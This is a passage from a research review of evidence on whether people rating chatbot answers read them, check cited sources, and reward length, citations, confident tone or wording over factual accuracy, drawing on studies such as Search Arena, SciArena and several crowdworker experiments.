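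After each vote, participants also selected a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The share who chose "more accurate" could have shown how often people think they are voting for accuracy, but de Langis and colleagues report only how sharing a reason related to agreement between raters.

The blurred page could also make raters skip more than they would on a normal page, because uncovering text takes effort, or make them read more carefully, because the window is narrow. Of the 20 people in a pilot study who commented on the blurring, seven disliked it because it slowed them down, and eight were positive, some because it helped them concentrate.

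*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits with unblurred text. The study used webcams and mouse movements to track Mechanical Turk workers as they questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and wrote their own questions, so they had more reason to care about the answers than someone judging a stranger's conversation. The dataset includes 695 side-by-side comparisons.

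On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and they stayed at the beginning longer when the answer was longer. Individuals varied a lot. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one of the researchers' thresholds for the share of recorded gaze that fell on the answers and the share of the text viewed. After reading the summaries that workers had to write, the researchers removed 24 of them, who had done 9.4% of the tasks. Falling below a threshold doesn't prove that a worker didn't read, because webcam tracking is imprecise. De Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking partly because they consider webcams unsuitable for measuring the small eye movements of reading. Still, the number is a reason for caution about studies that don't record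 attention, because a vote alone doesn't show whether the rater read the answers.

Chang and colleagues also tried to predict which answer a worker would prefer. Models given only the question and the answers were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time. Workers were more likely to prefer an answer the further they had read into it. The researchers explain this by saying that people keep reading what they like, but reading more of an answer may also lead people to prefer it.

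Chang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of the text-only models to their choice of widely used chatbots, whose answers usually contain no errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. When people choose between such answers without a source, their votes can contain very little information about accuracy, however carefully they read.

### The missing record of source use

Neither tracking study supplied a document, so neither can show whether raters check one. Chiesurin and colleagues did supply a passage, but they didn't track raters' attention, and raters could read the passage without clicking because it was on the same page as the answers. None of the other comparisons described so far includes a log of which sources raters opened before they voted, so this evidence lacks the most direct measurement of source-checking.

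A record of visitors' clicks on the citations in Search Arena would be a natural place to start, but it would need careful interpretation. Chang and colleagues remark that people seldom open the links chatbots provide, and that when they do, it is unclear what the click means. Someone may open a page to check a claim, or to read more about a subject they already trust the chatbot on. A visitor who recognises a reliable website by name may also judge sensibly without clicking.

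*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends giving raters clear rubrics and external tools for assessing citations. If one of these tools were a document viewer built into the voting page, it could also record which passages raters opened and for how long.

An experimenter could extend PreferRead's method by adding the source passage as a fourth blurred section and inserting an error into one of the answers. The recording would show whether the rater had uncovered the source sentence that contradicts the error before voting. If the rater had uncovered it and still voted for the answer with the error, the experimenter could then ask whether the rater had noticed the contradiction.

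## What do raters reward instead?

Raters always see the wording of the answers, whether or not they open the source. The systems in the 2023 preference task differed in several features of wording at once. Other experiments have varied such features one at a time, but hardly any also showed raters a source.

### The same facts in different words

Chiesurin and colleagues followed the preference task with a separate experiment on trust. They tested three features of wording, with 15 pairs of answers for each. They edited the answers so that the two in a pair differed only in the feature being tested. Workers read the conversation and chose the more trustworthy answer, or ticked "I can't decide". Each pair received 20 votes, for a total of 300 per feature.

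| Feature | More trusted version | Less trusted version | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical alignment | High: 58% | Low: 32% | 10% |
| Sentence form | Short full sentence: 66% | Fragment: 26% | 7% |
| Pronouns | Without: 49% | With: 31% | 19% |

Lexical alignment is the share of the question's words that an answer repeats, and half was the cutoff between low and high. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid" is highly aligned, while the fragment "Madrid" has no alignment. The pronoun result is the weakest of the three. Workers reached a majority on only 53% of the pronoun pairs, compared with 80% for alignment and 86% for sentence form.

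These votes show that form affects trust, but they don't show that workers failed to check facts. Workers had no passage to check against, the researchers used only faithful answers, and the instructions said that all the answers were correct. A worker who believed this had little except form to judge, and might still check every claim if the task supplied a source. The preference is also easy to defend, since an answer that repeats the question makes clear which question it answers.

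Chiesurin and colleagues think lexical alignment also strongly influenced the earlier preference votes. But workers preferred the human answers to the baseline about as strongly as they preferred DPR+GPT-3's, even though the human answers repeated on average only 11% of the question's words, compared with 37% for DPR+GPT-3 and 9% for the baseline. Alignment may have helped DPR+GPT-3, but it can't be the main thing these workers rewarded.

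Length can also raise trust when the facts stay the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions, then explain the answers at three lengths. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

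The explanations also varied in how certain they sounded. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation sounded hesitant when confidence was low, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Treating tone as evidence is sensible if it tracks how likely an answer is to be right. The tone of the models' default explanations wasn't a reliable guide, and participants overestimated how often the answers were right.

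Merely adding an explanation has a similar effect. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than without one.

There is much less evidence about formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, one of them an author, each compared 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used Markdown (headings, bold type and lists). They preferred the Markdown answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but that is too small a sample to distinguish this result from no preference. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose Markdown almost every time, so findings about formatting from automated judges may not apply to people.

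### Confident answers and unreported errors

The trust experiment used only correct answers. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied answers that often contained errors, to see how much those errors affect an overall score. The tasks were to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or answer a how-to question. Four models and human writers supplied 900 answers.

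One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten kinds of error. They checked whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted or irrelevant, and whether it refused a reasonable request, contradicted itself or claimed to do things a chatbot can't do. They also checked whether it stated something false about the world (a factuality error) or misrepresented information in the request (an inconsistency error). Inconsistency is the closest of these to a failure of grounding, because a request for a summary included the whole article. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

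The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors with a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had nonzero coefficients. The coefficient for refusal was the largest by a clear margin, and those for factuality and inconsistency were much smaller. The other four errors were also the rarest, so the regression can't show whether raters would care about them.

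A low weight for factuality could mean that raters missed or forgave errors, but it could also mean that the error labels were poor. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain a factual error, but workers flag only 4% of answers and are right about half of those. Then 50% of the flagged answers and 19% of the unflagged ones contain errors, so the regression would pick up only about a third of the true effect.

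The second experiment suggests that the labels were this incomplete. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

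| Style of the answers | Factuality errors: crowdworkers | Factuality errors: researchers | Inconsistency errors: crowdworkers | Inconsistency errors: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

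Crowdworkers reported a little over half as many factuality errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They missed most of the errors even though their task was to find them and their instructions told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The figures for inconsistency errors are more directly about sources. Workers could find these errors without searching, because the information was in the request, but they still reported only about an eighth as many in assertive answers as the researchers did.

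Complex language had no comparable effect. Workers reported slightly fewer factuality errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but the researchers also found fewer.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, and they had only about 60 examples for each of the five styles, so the differences between the styles' rates could easily be chance. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That should have led crowdworkers to report fewer errors in cautious answers, but they reported more.

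An attention check in the first experiment suggests one reason. Workers sometimes saw an answer that belonged to a different request. They correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false and self-contradictory more often, although neither problem depends on the request. Workers seem readier to report errors in answers they dislike. Assertive answers also got higher quality scores (the correlation was 0.68), so workers may have checked them less closely because they made a good first impression. Part of that correlation probably comes from refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

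Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores correlated more closely with the errors when the same worker had just marked them. Looking for errors seems to make people give them more weight in their scores, and raters who simply vote aren't prompted to look.

### Can people notice errors unaided?

Most people who use a chatbot see one answer and have no list of errors to look for. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) imitated this situation in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*. They used ten questions and four versions of each answer, which was either correct or had planted errors, with or without a source link. When an answer had errors, its link didn't support it. Each of 96 crowdworkers saw one version of the answer to each question and could open the links. They rated how correct the answer was, how confident they were in its accuracy, and how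 satisfied they were.

The researchers wanted the errors to be easy to detect. For example, one question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Spain, where wineries don't produce Malbec.

Workers mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4 out of 4. Łajewska and colleagues report that the errors had no significant effect on any of the ratings, including confidence and satisfaction, but their results table gives p = 0.014 for rated correctness, which would be significant at their own threshold of 0.05. If there was an effect, it was very small. The effect varied by question, so workers may have caught some of the errors.

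The workers may still have cared whether answers were true. Their satisfaction with an answer correlated strongly (0.63) with how correct they believed it to be. That correlation could come partly from a general impression influencing every rating, as in the attention check. But we would also expect it if the workers wanted accurate answers and couldn't tell which ones were accurate. They reported being rather unfamiliar with most of the topics.

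A second study by the same group shows that workers can notice some kinds of flaws. The answers in this study covered several viewpoints equally, mentioned several but developed only one, or gave just one. Workers rated answers lower on diversity, balance and satisfaction when viewpoints were missing. They probably noticed this flaw because readers can often tell from the text alone that an answer gives only one side, whereas they need outside knowledge to recognize that Penedès is the wrong place for Malbec.

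When readers can't tell whether an answer is true, they may judge it by how thorough it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who assessed chatbot answers over three rounds tended to treat dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They missed factual errors in the dense text.

### Length against accuracy

Raters don't need a source to see errors that are obvious enough. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, then varied the length, factual errors and language errors to make 12 versions of each answer. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table gives Elo ratings for some of the versions.

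| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | People with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. By the Elo formula, the crowdworkers' ratings give a correct 100-word answer only a 59% chance of beating a 100-word answer with several major errors, but a 67% chance of beating a correct 50-word answer. Crowdworkers favored length over accuracy when the two conflicted. The 100-word answer with major errors had a 58% chance of beating the correct 50-word one. Crowdworkers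 even rated it slightly above a correct 100-word answer with bad grammar.

The other group gave length about the same weight as the crowdworkers (68%) but preferred the correct answer to the one with major errors 83% of the time. This group cast few votes, so its ratings are rough, but they show that attentive readers could notice these errors without a source.

Many of the crowdworkers may not have read the answers. They could vote after 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers. Careless voting would weaken every preference, including the one for length, but a worker who barely reads can still see which answer is longer and vote for it. Wu and Aji also point out that the judging criteria included the level of detail, which made some preference for longer answers likely.

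### A wrong answer or no answer

Raters often prefer a made-up answer to an admission that the chatbot doesn't know. Refusals had the largest weight in the regression by Hosking and colleagues. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), by Li, Zhou and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

In one study, GPT-4-Turbo rated about 5,200 pairs of answers on nearly all of 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and number of errors, while length was measured by counting words. A logistic regression then estimated how much each property helped an answer win, with the others held equal. In many kinds of conversation, admitting limits was among the properties visitors liked least. When users expressed an opinion, visitors preferred answers that supported it. They cared little about whether an answer corrected a mistake in the question.

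These visitors mainly penalised severe errors. An answer with fewer severe errors than an otherwise equal rival had a 63% chance of winning, compared with 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones. On questions that called for knowledge, visitors valued the absence of severe errors most, just ahead of length. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary users penalise errors without being given a source.

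GPT-4-Turbo was more sensitive than people to severe errors, at 76%, but this comparison favours it because the model also supplied the error labels. It was likely to penalise the errors it could recognise, and people may have noticed others that it missed. These results are also correlations, because they come from a regression on existing votes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested their results by instructing four models to write answers with the properties that people liked most or least. Two of the researchers compared the new answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 80 questions. Aiming for the most-liked properties raised a model's win rate by at most 3.75 percentage points, or three questions. Aiming for the least-liked ones lowered it by 2.5 to 20 points, so it was apparently much easier to lower the win rate through style than to raise it.

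None of these votes show whether people realised that the answer they chose was wrong. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed workers two ChatGPT replies to a question about an event too recent for the model to know about. The instructions explained that in one reply ChatGPT admitted it didn't know, and that the other gave false information. Workers still preferred the false reply in 247 of 355 choices (69.6%). The share was 68.3% in a version where they then had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true.

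Raters had already been told which reply was false, so this result shows how they weighed falsehood, not whether they could detect it. It doesn't show that people prefer a false answer to a true one, because neither reply contained the information the user wanted. Still, preferring the false reply to the admission is hard to justify on grounds of usefulness, since only the false reply could mislead someone.

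There are reasons to be careful with the figure. Participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident but inaccurate ones, and some commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust. In the version with the follow-up question, workers with a bachelor's degree chose the false reply 76% of the time, compared with 16% for workers with more education and 10% for the few with only a high-school education. It is hard to see why the middle group would prefer falsehoods so much more than the other two. A group of workers with similar profiles may have answered carelessly.

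Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also compared an ordinary reply with a copy that underlined true statements and crossed out false ones. Workers preferred the unmarked copy 60.1% of the time. Both copies contained the same false statements, so the preference was for clean text, and participants described the unmarked version as neater. The preference fell to 51% when workers knew they would have to judge the truth of a sentence afterwards, with a 30-second delay for a wrong answer. People may therefore value help with checking more when they have a use for it.

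### Longer answers can be better answers

In *RSI Arena* (2026), people asked their own questions and compared the answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. These votes weren't necessarily mistakes, since the extra text can be useful. The three lowest-rated models also often gave very short answers, which may have been inadequate.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, while only 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who tended to ask for shorter responses also gave length less weight in their ratings. So these participants rewarded length at least partly because of a real preference, which varied from person to person.

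Statistical corrections for length are difficult to interpret. Adjusting the votes in *RSI Arena* for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 to 208 points. The smaller gap is fairer if raters reward length for its own sake, but if the longer answers were more informative, the adjustment removes some of the quality the votes were supposed to measure.

To separate a preference for length from a preference for information, an experimenter could write three longer versions of the same short answer. One would add only padding, another correct and relevant facts, and the third similar claims that the source doesn't support. Raters who like length itself would prefer the padded version to the short one, while raters who want information would not. Only raters who checked the source would consistently favour the supported facts over the unsupported claims.

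None of the studies here used all three versions, but some used parts of this design. Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer fixed while changing the length of the explanation. Wu and Aji crossed length with errors, so they could see what happened when the shorter answer was the accurate one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual relationship between length and quality.

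Yang and colleagues asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In the original comparisons, the better document was the longer one 99.3% of the time. The researchers therefore kept the excellent document and regenerated the other to be longer. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the other had 500, the new version had about 1,500. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

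These two figures give an estimate of how much length mattered, if we assume that being shorter hurts the excellent document as much as being longer helped it. Let L be the advantage it gets from being longer, and Q its advantage from everything else. Its win rate is then 50% + Q + L before the change and 50% + Q − L afterwards. Solving for both gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. The excellent document would therefore win about 57% of the time at equal length, and length accounts for about two thirds of its original advantage. That share is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 94%.

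Even this experiment can't show that the lawyers were biased, because the regenerated documents may have used their extra words for additional analysis, which would be a good reason to prefer them. But in the original comparisons, the size of the length difference hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the better document 64% of the time when it was at most 337 words longer, and 66% of the time when it was at least 962 words longer. If they had been rewarding the additional content, we would expect several hundred more words to have had a larger effect.

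## Do citations in an answer lead people to check it?

Like length, citations are visible at a glance, so a rater can favour an answer for having many of them without opening any. They also let the rater check the answer, but this takes more effort than reading a passage on the same page, because the rater has to open each link and find the relevant part. An answer can also have many links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median of eight references per summary in 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google adds to its search results.

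### How often people open the links

Ordinary searchers rarely open the sources cited in an AI summary. In a panel of Google users, only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Users also clicked ordinary results less often on these pages, in 8% of visits compared with 15% on pages without a summary.

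Many searches don't call for a check, and some of these users may not have read the summary. People who know they are in a study seem to look at citations more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Satisfaction was high for most of the systems tested, including Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

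Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Participants checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation, which revealed the web address, so participants probably read the cited pages even less often.

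About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. The share was 58% among those whose answers had five citations and 25% among those whose answers had one. More links may make people more curious, but they also make it easier to hover over one by accident.

### Whether votes depend on what the cited pages say

If few voters open the links, their votes shouldn't depend much on whether the linked pages support the answer. The largest test of this is Search Arena, the voting site for models that search the web. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from visitors in 136 countries. Visitors wrote their own questions and could vote at any point in the conversation. About 19% of the questions asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations or analysis, where a single page would rarely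 be enough to show which answer was better.

The researchers report no click data, so they looked in the votes for signs that raters had checked the answers. They first added the number of citations to a Bradley–Terry model and found that answers with more citations tended to win. The effect was largest for questions that asked for analysis and wasn't significant for requests for practical guidance.

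The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in the answers. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question, 780 in total, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split the answers into claims and paired each claim with its link. It then compared each claim with the page's text and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The researchers counted the labels for each answer and added the counts to the regression.

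| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, if all else is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – |

The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are almost equal, as we would expect if voters only noticed how many citations an answer has. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two kinds of citation.

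The result is evidence against the idea that nearly all voters check citations, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a share of 5% from one of 50%. With 780 votes, and citation counts scaled to a standard deviation of one, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least ±0.14, and the difference between them has a margin of about ±0.2. If half of the voters ignored irrelevant citations and the other half treated them like supporting ones, the coefficient for irrelevant citations would be about 0.15 instead of 0.29, a gap that a study of this size could easily miss.

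The labels add to the uncertainty. The model could choose from only three, and its instructions reserved "irrelevant" for claims with no connection to the page, so a claim that the page partly supports had no clear label. The researchers found that some citations labelled irrelevant led to loosely related pages, and some were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the source. A voter who opened such a page could see that it was on the right subject and reasonably be satisfied. Human experts checked some of the labels, but any remaining mistakes would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are.

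The result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret. If voters only counted citations, contradicting ones should have helped an answer as much as the others. Some voters may have noticed the contradictions, or contradictions may have been too rare for the regression to estimate their effect.

### Citations or better research?

These correlations may partly reflect better research in the answers with more citations. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use a large amount of search material, and 57.6% on the medium setting. The larger setting led it to cite more sources, but may also have given it better information. Answers with more cited claims are also likely to be longer, so length could explain part of the apparent effect of citations.

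Miroyan and colleagues ran one comparison that separates the benefits of searching from the appeal of citations. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary version of the site, and hid the citations. Overall, visitors preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. But on questions that asked for a specific fact, they significantly preferred the version with search. Because the citations were hidden, something else in the answers must have appealed to them.

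On Search Arena, the version of Gemini without search lost 126 comparisons against models that could search, won 90 and tied 99. Visitors expected web search, and this model had neither up-to-date information nor links, yet it won 42% of the comparisons that had a winner. So citations can't have been decisive for most voters.

The researchers treat a vote as a personal preference rather than a judgement of which answer is correct, because only the person who asked knows what they wanted. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This shows that the votes weren't purely random, but experts and visitors may both have preferred the clearer answer without opening a link.

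Other voters may also behave differently: researchers voting on answers about scientific literature in SciArena gave a contrary result on irrelevant citations.

### The choice of source

Voters can often see which website an answer cites without opening the page. In the Search Arena votes, citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow had a small positive coefficient (0.073), and citing Wikipedia had a small negative one (−0.071). Voters may have considered where the information came from, or they may have responded only to what the answers said. In an example from Miroyan and colleagues, an answer that used Wikipedia for a question about sports news lost to one that used a news site with more recent information. A voter could see that the losing answer was out of date without knowing where either came from.

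Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same data and found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news outlets had a significant effect on votes. The analysis covered 1,534 comparisons in which each answer cited at least one news outlet and the visitor picked a winner. Quality scores, available for most outlets, were based on ratings compiled from organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Political leaning was based on which outlets Democratic and Republican voters share on Twitter.

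Voters had few low-quality outlets to reject, however. Among news citations with a quality rating, 90% of those from Perplexity's models and 96% of those from OpenAI's went to high-quality outlets, with other companies' models in between. An outlet's reputation is also a poor substitute for checking, because a reputable newspaper can publish an article that doesn't support the claim. Yang suggests that users may not examine sources closely as long as an answer has some. This fits the result, but other explanations are possible.

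Using regression, Yang found positive effects of both length and citation count in the full dataset, but only of length when both answers cited news. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference, because 1,534 votes should be enough to detect an effect as large as the 0.209 that Miroyan and colleagues found.

Voters may want to see some sources but care less about how many. Or the questions that lead both models to cite news may differ from other questions. Either way, the effect of citation count on votes doesn't hold in general.

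### Random and invalid citations

Ding and colleagues changed only the links, so the answers with citations weren't better researched than those without. They randomly assigned participants to answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random links that the system had found for earlier participants' questions. The chatbot hadn't used any of these pages, so even the valid citations were only likely to be relevant.

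Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant, which fits the idea that the presence of citations matters more than their number. In a regression that also accounted for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations lowered it by 0.27 points relative to valid ones.

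Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but it is unclear whether random citations did. Based on the two coefficients, trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and the group sizes imply a margin of error of about 0.2 or more.

Participants checked too few answers for noticing bad links to explain why they trusted answers with random citations less. They checked one answer in ten, so random links would have had to lower trust in those answers by almost three points to account for the whole 0.27 difference. Trust in the checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

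Some of the difference may be chance. The regression treats the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Only 87 people saw random citations, and a few unusually sceptical ones could have lowered the average.

Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people monitor what they don't trust. We can't tell from the correlation whether people checked because they already doubted the answers or began to doubt them after seeing the web addresses. But seeing a random link didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

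In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants rated Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. A randomly chosen group of 785 saw the answers with links to references. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a very small effect that was significant for only three of the nine questions.

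The people who saw references also got some answers with an invalid reference, and these lowered their trust by only 0.02 points, which wasn't significant. Li and Aral describe this as trust in a "veneer of rigor". But for seven of the questions, they replaced only one of an answer's references with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. For the other two, Google's original references were already invented. A participant would have had to open the replaced link to find the problem, and could still have decided that the remaining references were good enough.

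This experiment also gives the most direct evidence on whether citations lead people to check. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent more time on each answer than those who saw the same text without them. The extra clicks are expected, because the other group had no references to click on, but the extra time suggests that the links led at least some people to look further. Looking further didn't make them noticeably better at telling answers with an invalid reference from the rest.

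### Do people find well-cited answers more useful?

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found a case where answers with less accurate citations seemed more useful to people (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*). They put 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Trained crowdworkers first rated how fluent and useful each answer was, then checked its citations.

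The workers' judgements gave two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, so a sentence without a citation lowers recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

| System | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
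| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Citation precision averaged 74.5% and citation recall averaged 51.5%. Systems with higher usefulness ratings tended to have lower citation precision, with a correlation of −0.96. This correlation was calculated from the averages of just four systems, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points, so it doesn't show that people comparing two answers to the same question would choose the one with worse citations.

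Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the others did, so its citations usually supported its sentences, even when the sentences didn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The workers had good reason to find such an answer less useful, even if its citations were accurate.

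Workers rated YouChat's answers the most useful, although citations fully supported only about one in nine of its sentences. They gave these ratings before they judged the citations, so the ratings show that an answer can impress people who haven't checked it yet.

These workers took about four minutes on average to rate an answer and go through its citations, and they were paid a dollar per answer. A visitor to a public voting site would need about eight minutes to do the same for two answers, without being paid.

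Later systems seem to cite more accurately. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked four chatbots in the second half of 2025 about 100 false or disputed claims. Cited pages supported 74% of the factual claims in Qwen's answers, 83% in GPT-4o's, 85% in GPT-5's and 86% in Perplexity's.

These figures aren't directly comparable with recall in the 2023 audit. A language model made the judgements, and it judged small claims instead of whole sentences, so one unsupported detail lowered the score less. When part of an answer had no citation, Vykopal and colleagues also compared it with all the pages cited in the conversation, while the earlier audit counted a sentence without a citation as unsupported. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than the difference between the figures. If 15% of the claims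 in an answer lack support, a reader who opens one or two of the links could easily miss them.

Some answers still have no links to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI-written summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of them (9%) cited nothing. Longer, more complex or riskier questions were more likely to get summaries without citations, so readers more often had no links to check when a mistake could do more harm.

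Counting citations is not a reliable way to judge accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models that were told to cite their sources when answering questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro gave citations least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but was the third most accurate model, at 93.7%. GPT-5 gave them in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, which is far from statistically significant with so few models.

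## Do expert raters check more than crowds?

Experts may vote for more accurate answers without opening more sources, because someone who knows a subject can often recognise a false claim from memory. Most studies of expert raters record only their votes or stated reasons, so it is hard to tell what they checked from what they already knew. The most useful evidence comes from votes on scientific answers with citations, since a researcher usually knows the field but not every cited paper.

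### Researchers' votes on cited papers

In SciArena's first three months, its 102 researchers cast 13,204 votes and picked a winner in 93% of them. The researchers were all graduate students, so they were specialists but mostly not senior ones. For each question, the site searched a database of research papers and gave the 30 most relevant passages and abstracts to two models, which cited them in their answers.

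Zhao and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the votes at random and had OpenAI's o4-mini compare each citation with the retrieved text of the cited paper. They counted citations that supported the answer in one category and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it in another. Then they added the counts to a Bradley–Terry model, as Miroyan and colleagues had done for Search Arena.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, if all else is equal |
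|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant or contradicting citations | −0.154 | 46% |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 51% |
| Length | 0.141 | 54% |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer on Search Arena about as much as supporting ones, but in SciArena, citations that didn't support the answer made it less likely to win. If the counts are on the same scale as in the Search Arena analysis, each of the first two coefficients has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so chance can't explain the gap between them.

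These votes fit the idea that researchers check citations, but voters may also have rejected answers that misdescribed papers because those answers made claims a specialist knows are wrong, or strayed from the question. And because the category combines contradictions with irrelevant citations, its coefficient could be negative even if voters punished only the contradictions.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 votes comparing OpenAI's o3, the top-ranked model, with other leading models. They attribute its success to more detail about the cited papers, more precise terminology, clearer structure and broader coverage, all of which a voter can see without opening a paper.

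In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, both answers cite the same study of how many meanings children's words have. Growth slows at about 31 months of age in Claude 4 Opus's answer and near 32 months in o3's. Zhao and colleagues praise o3's answer for its detail and don't comment on the discrepancy. It may only be rounding, but a reader would have to open the study to find out.

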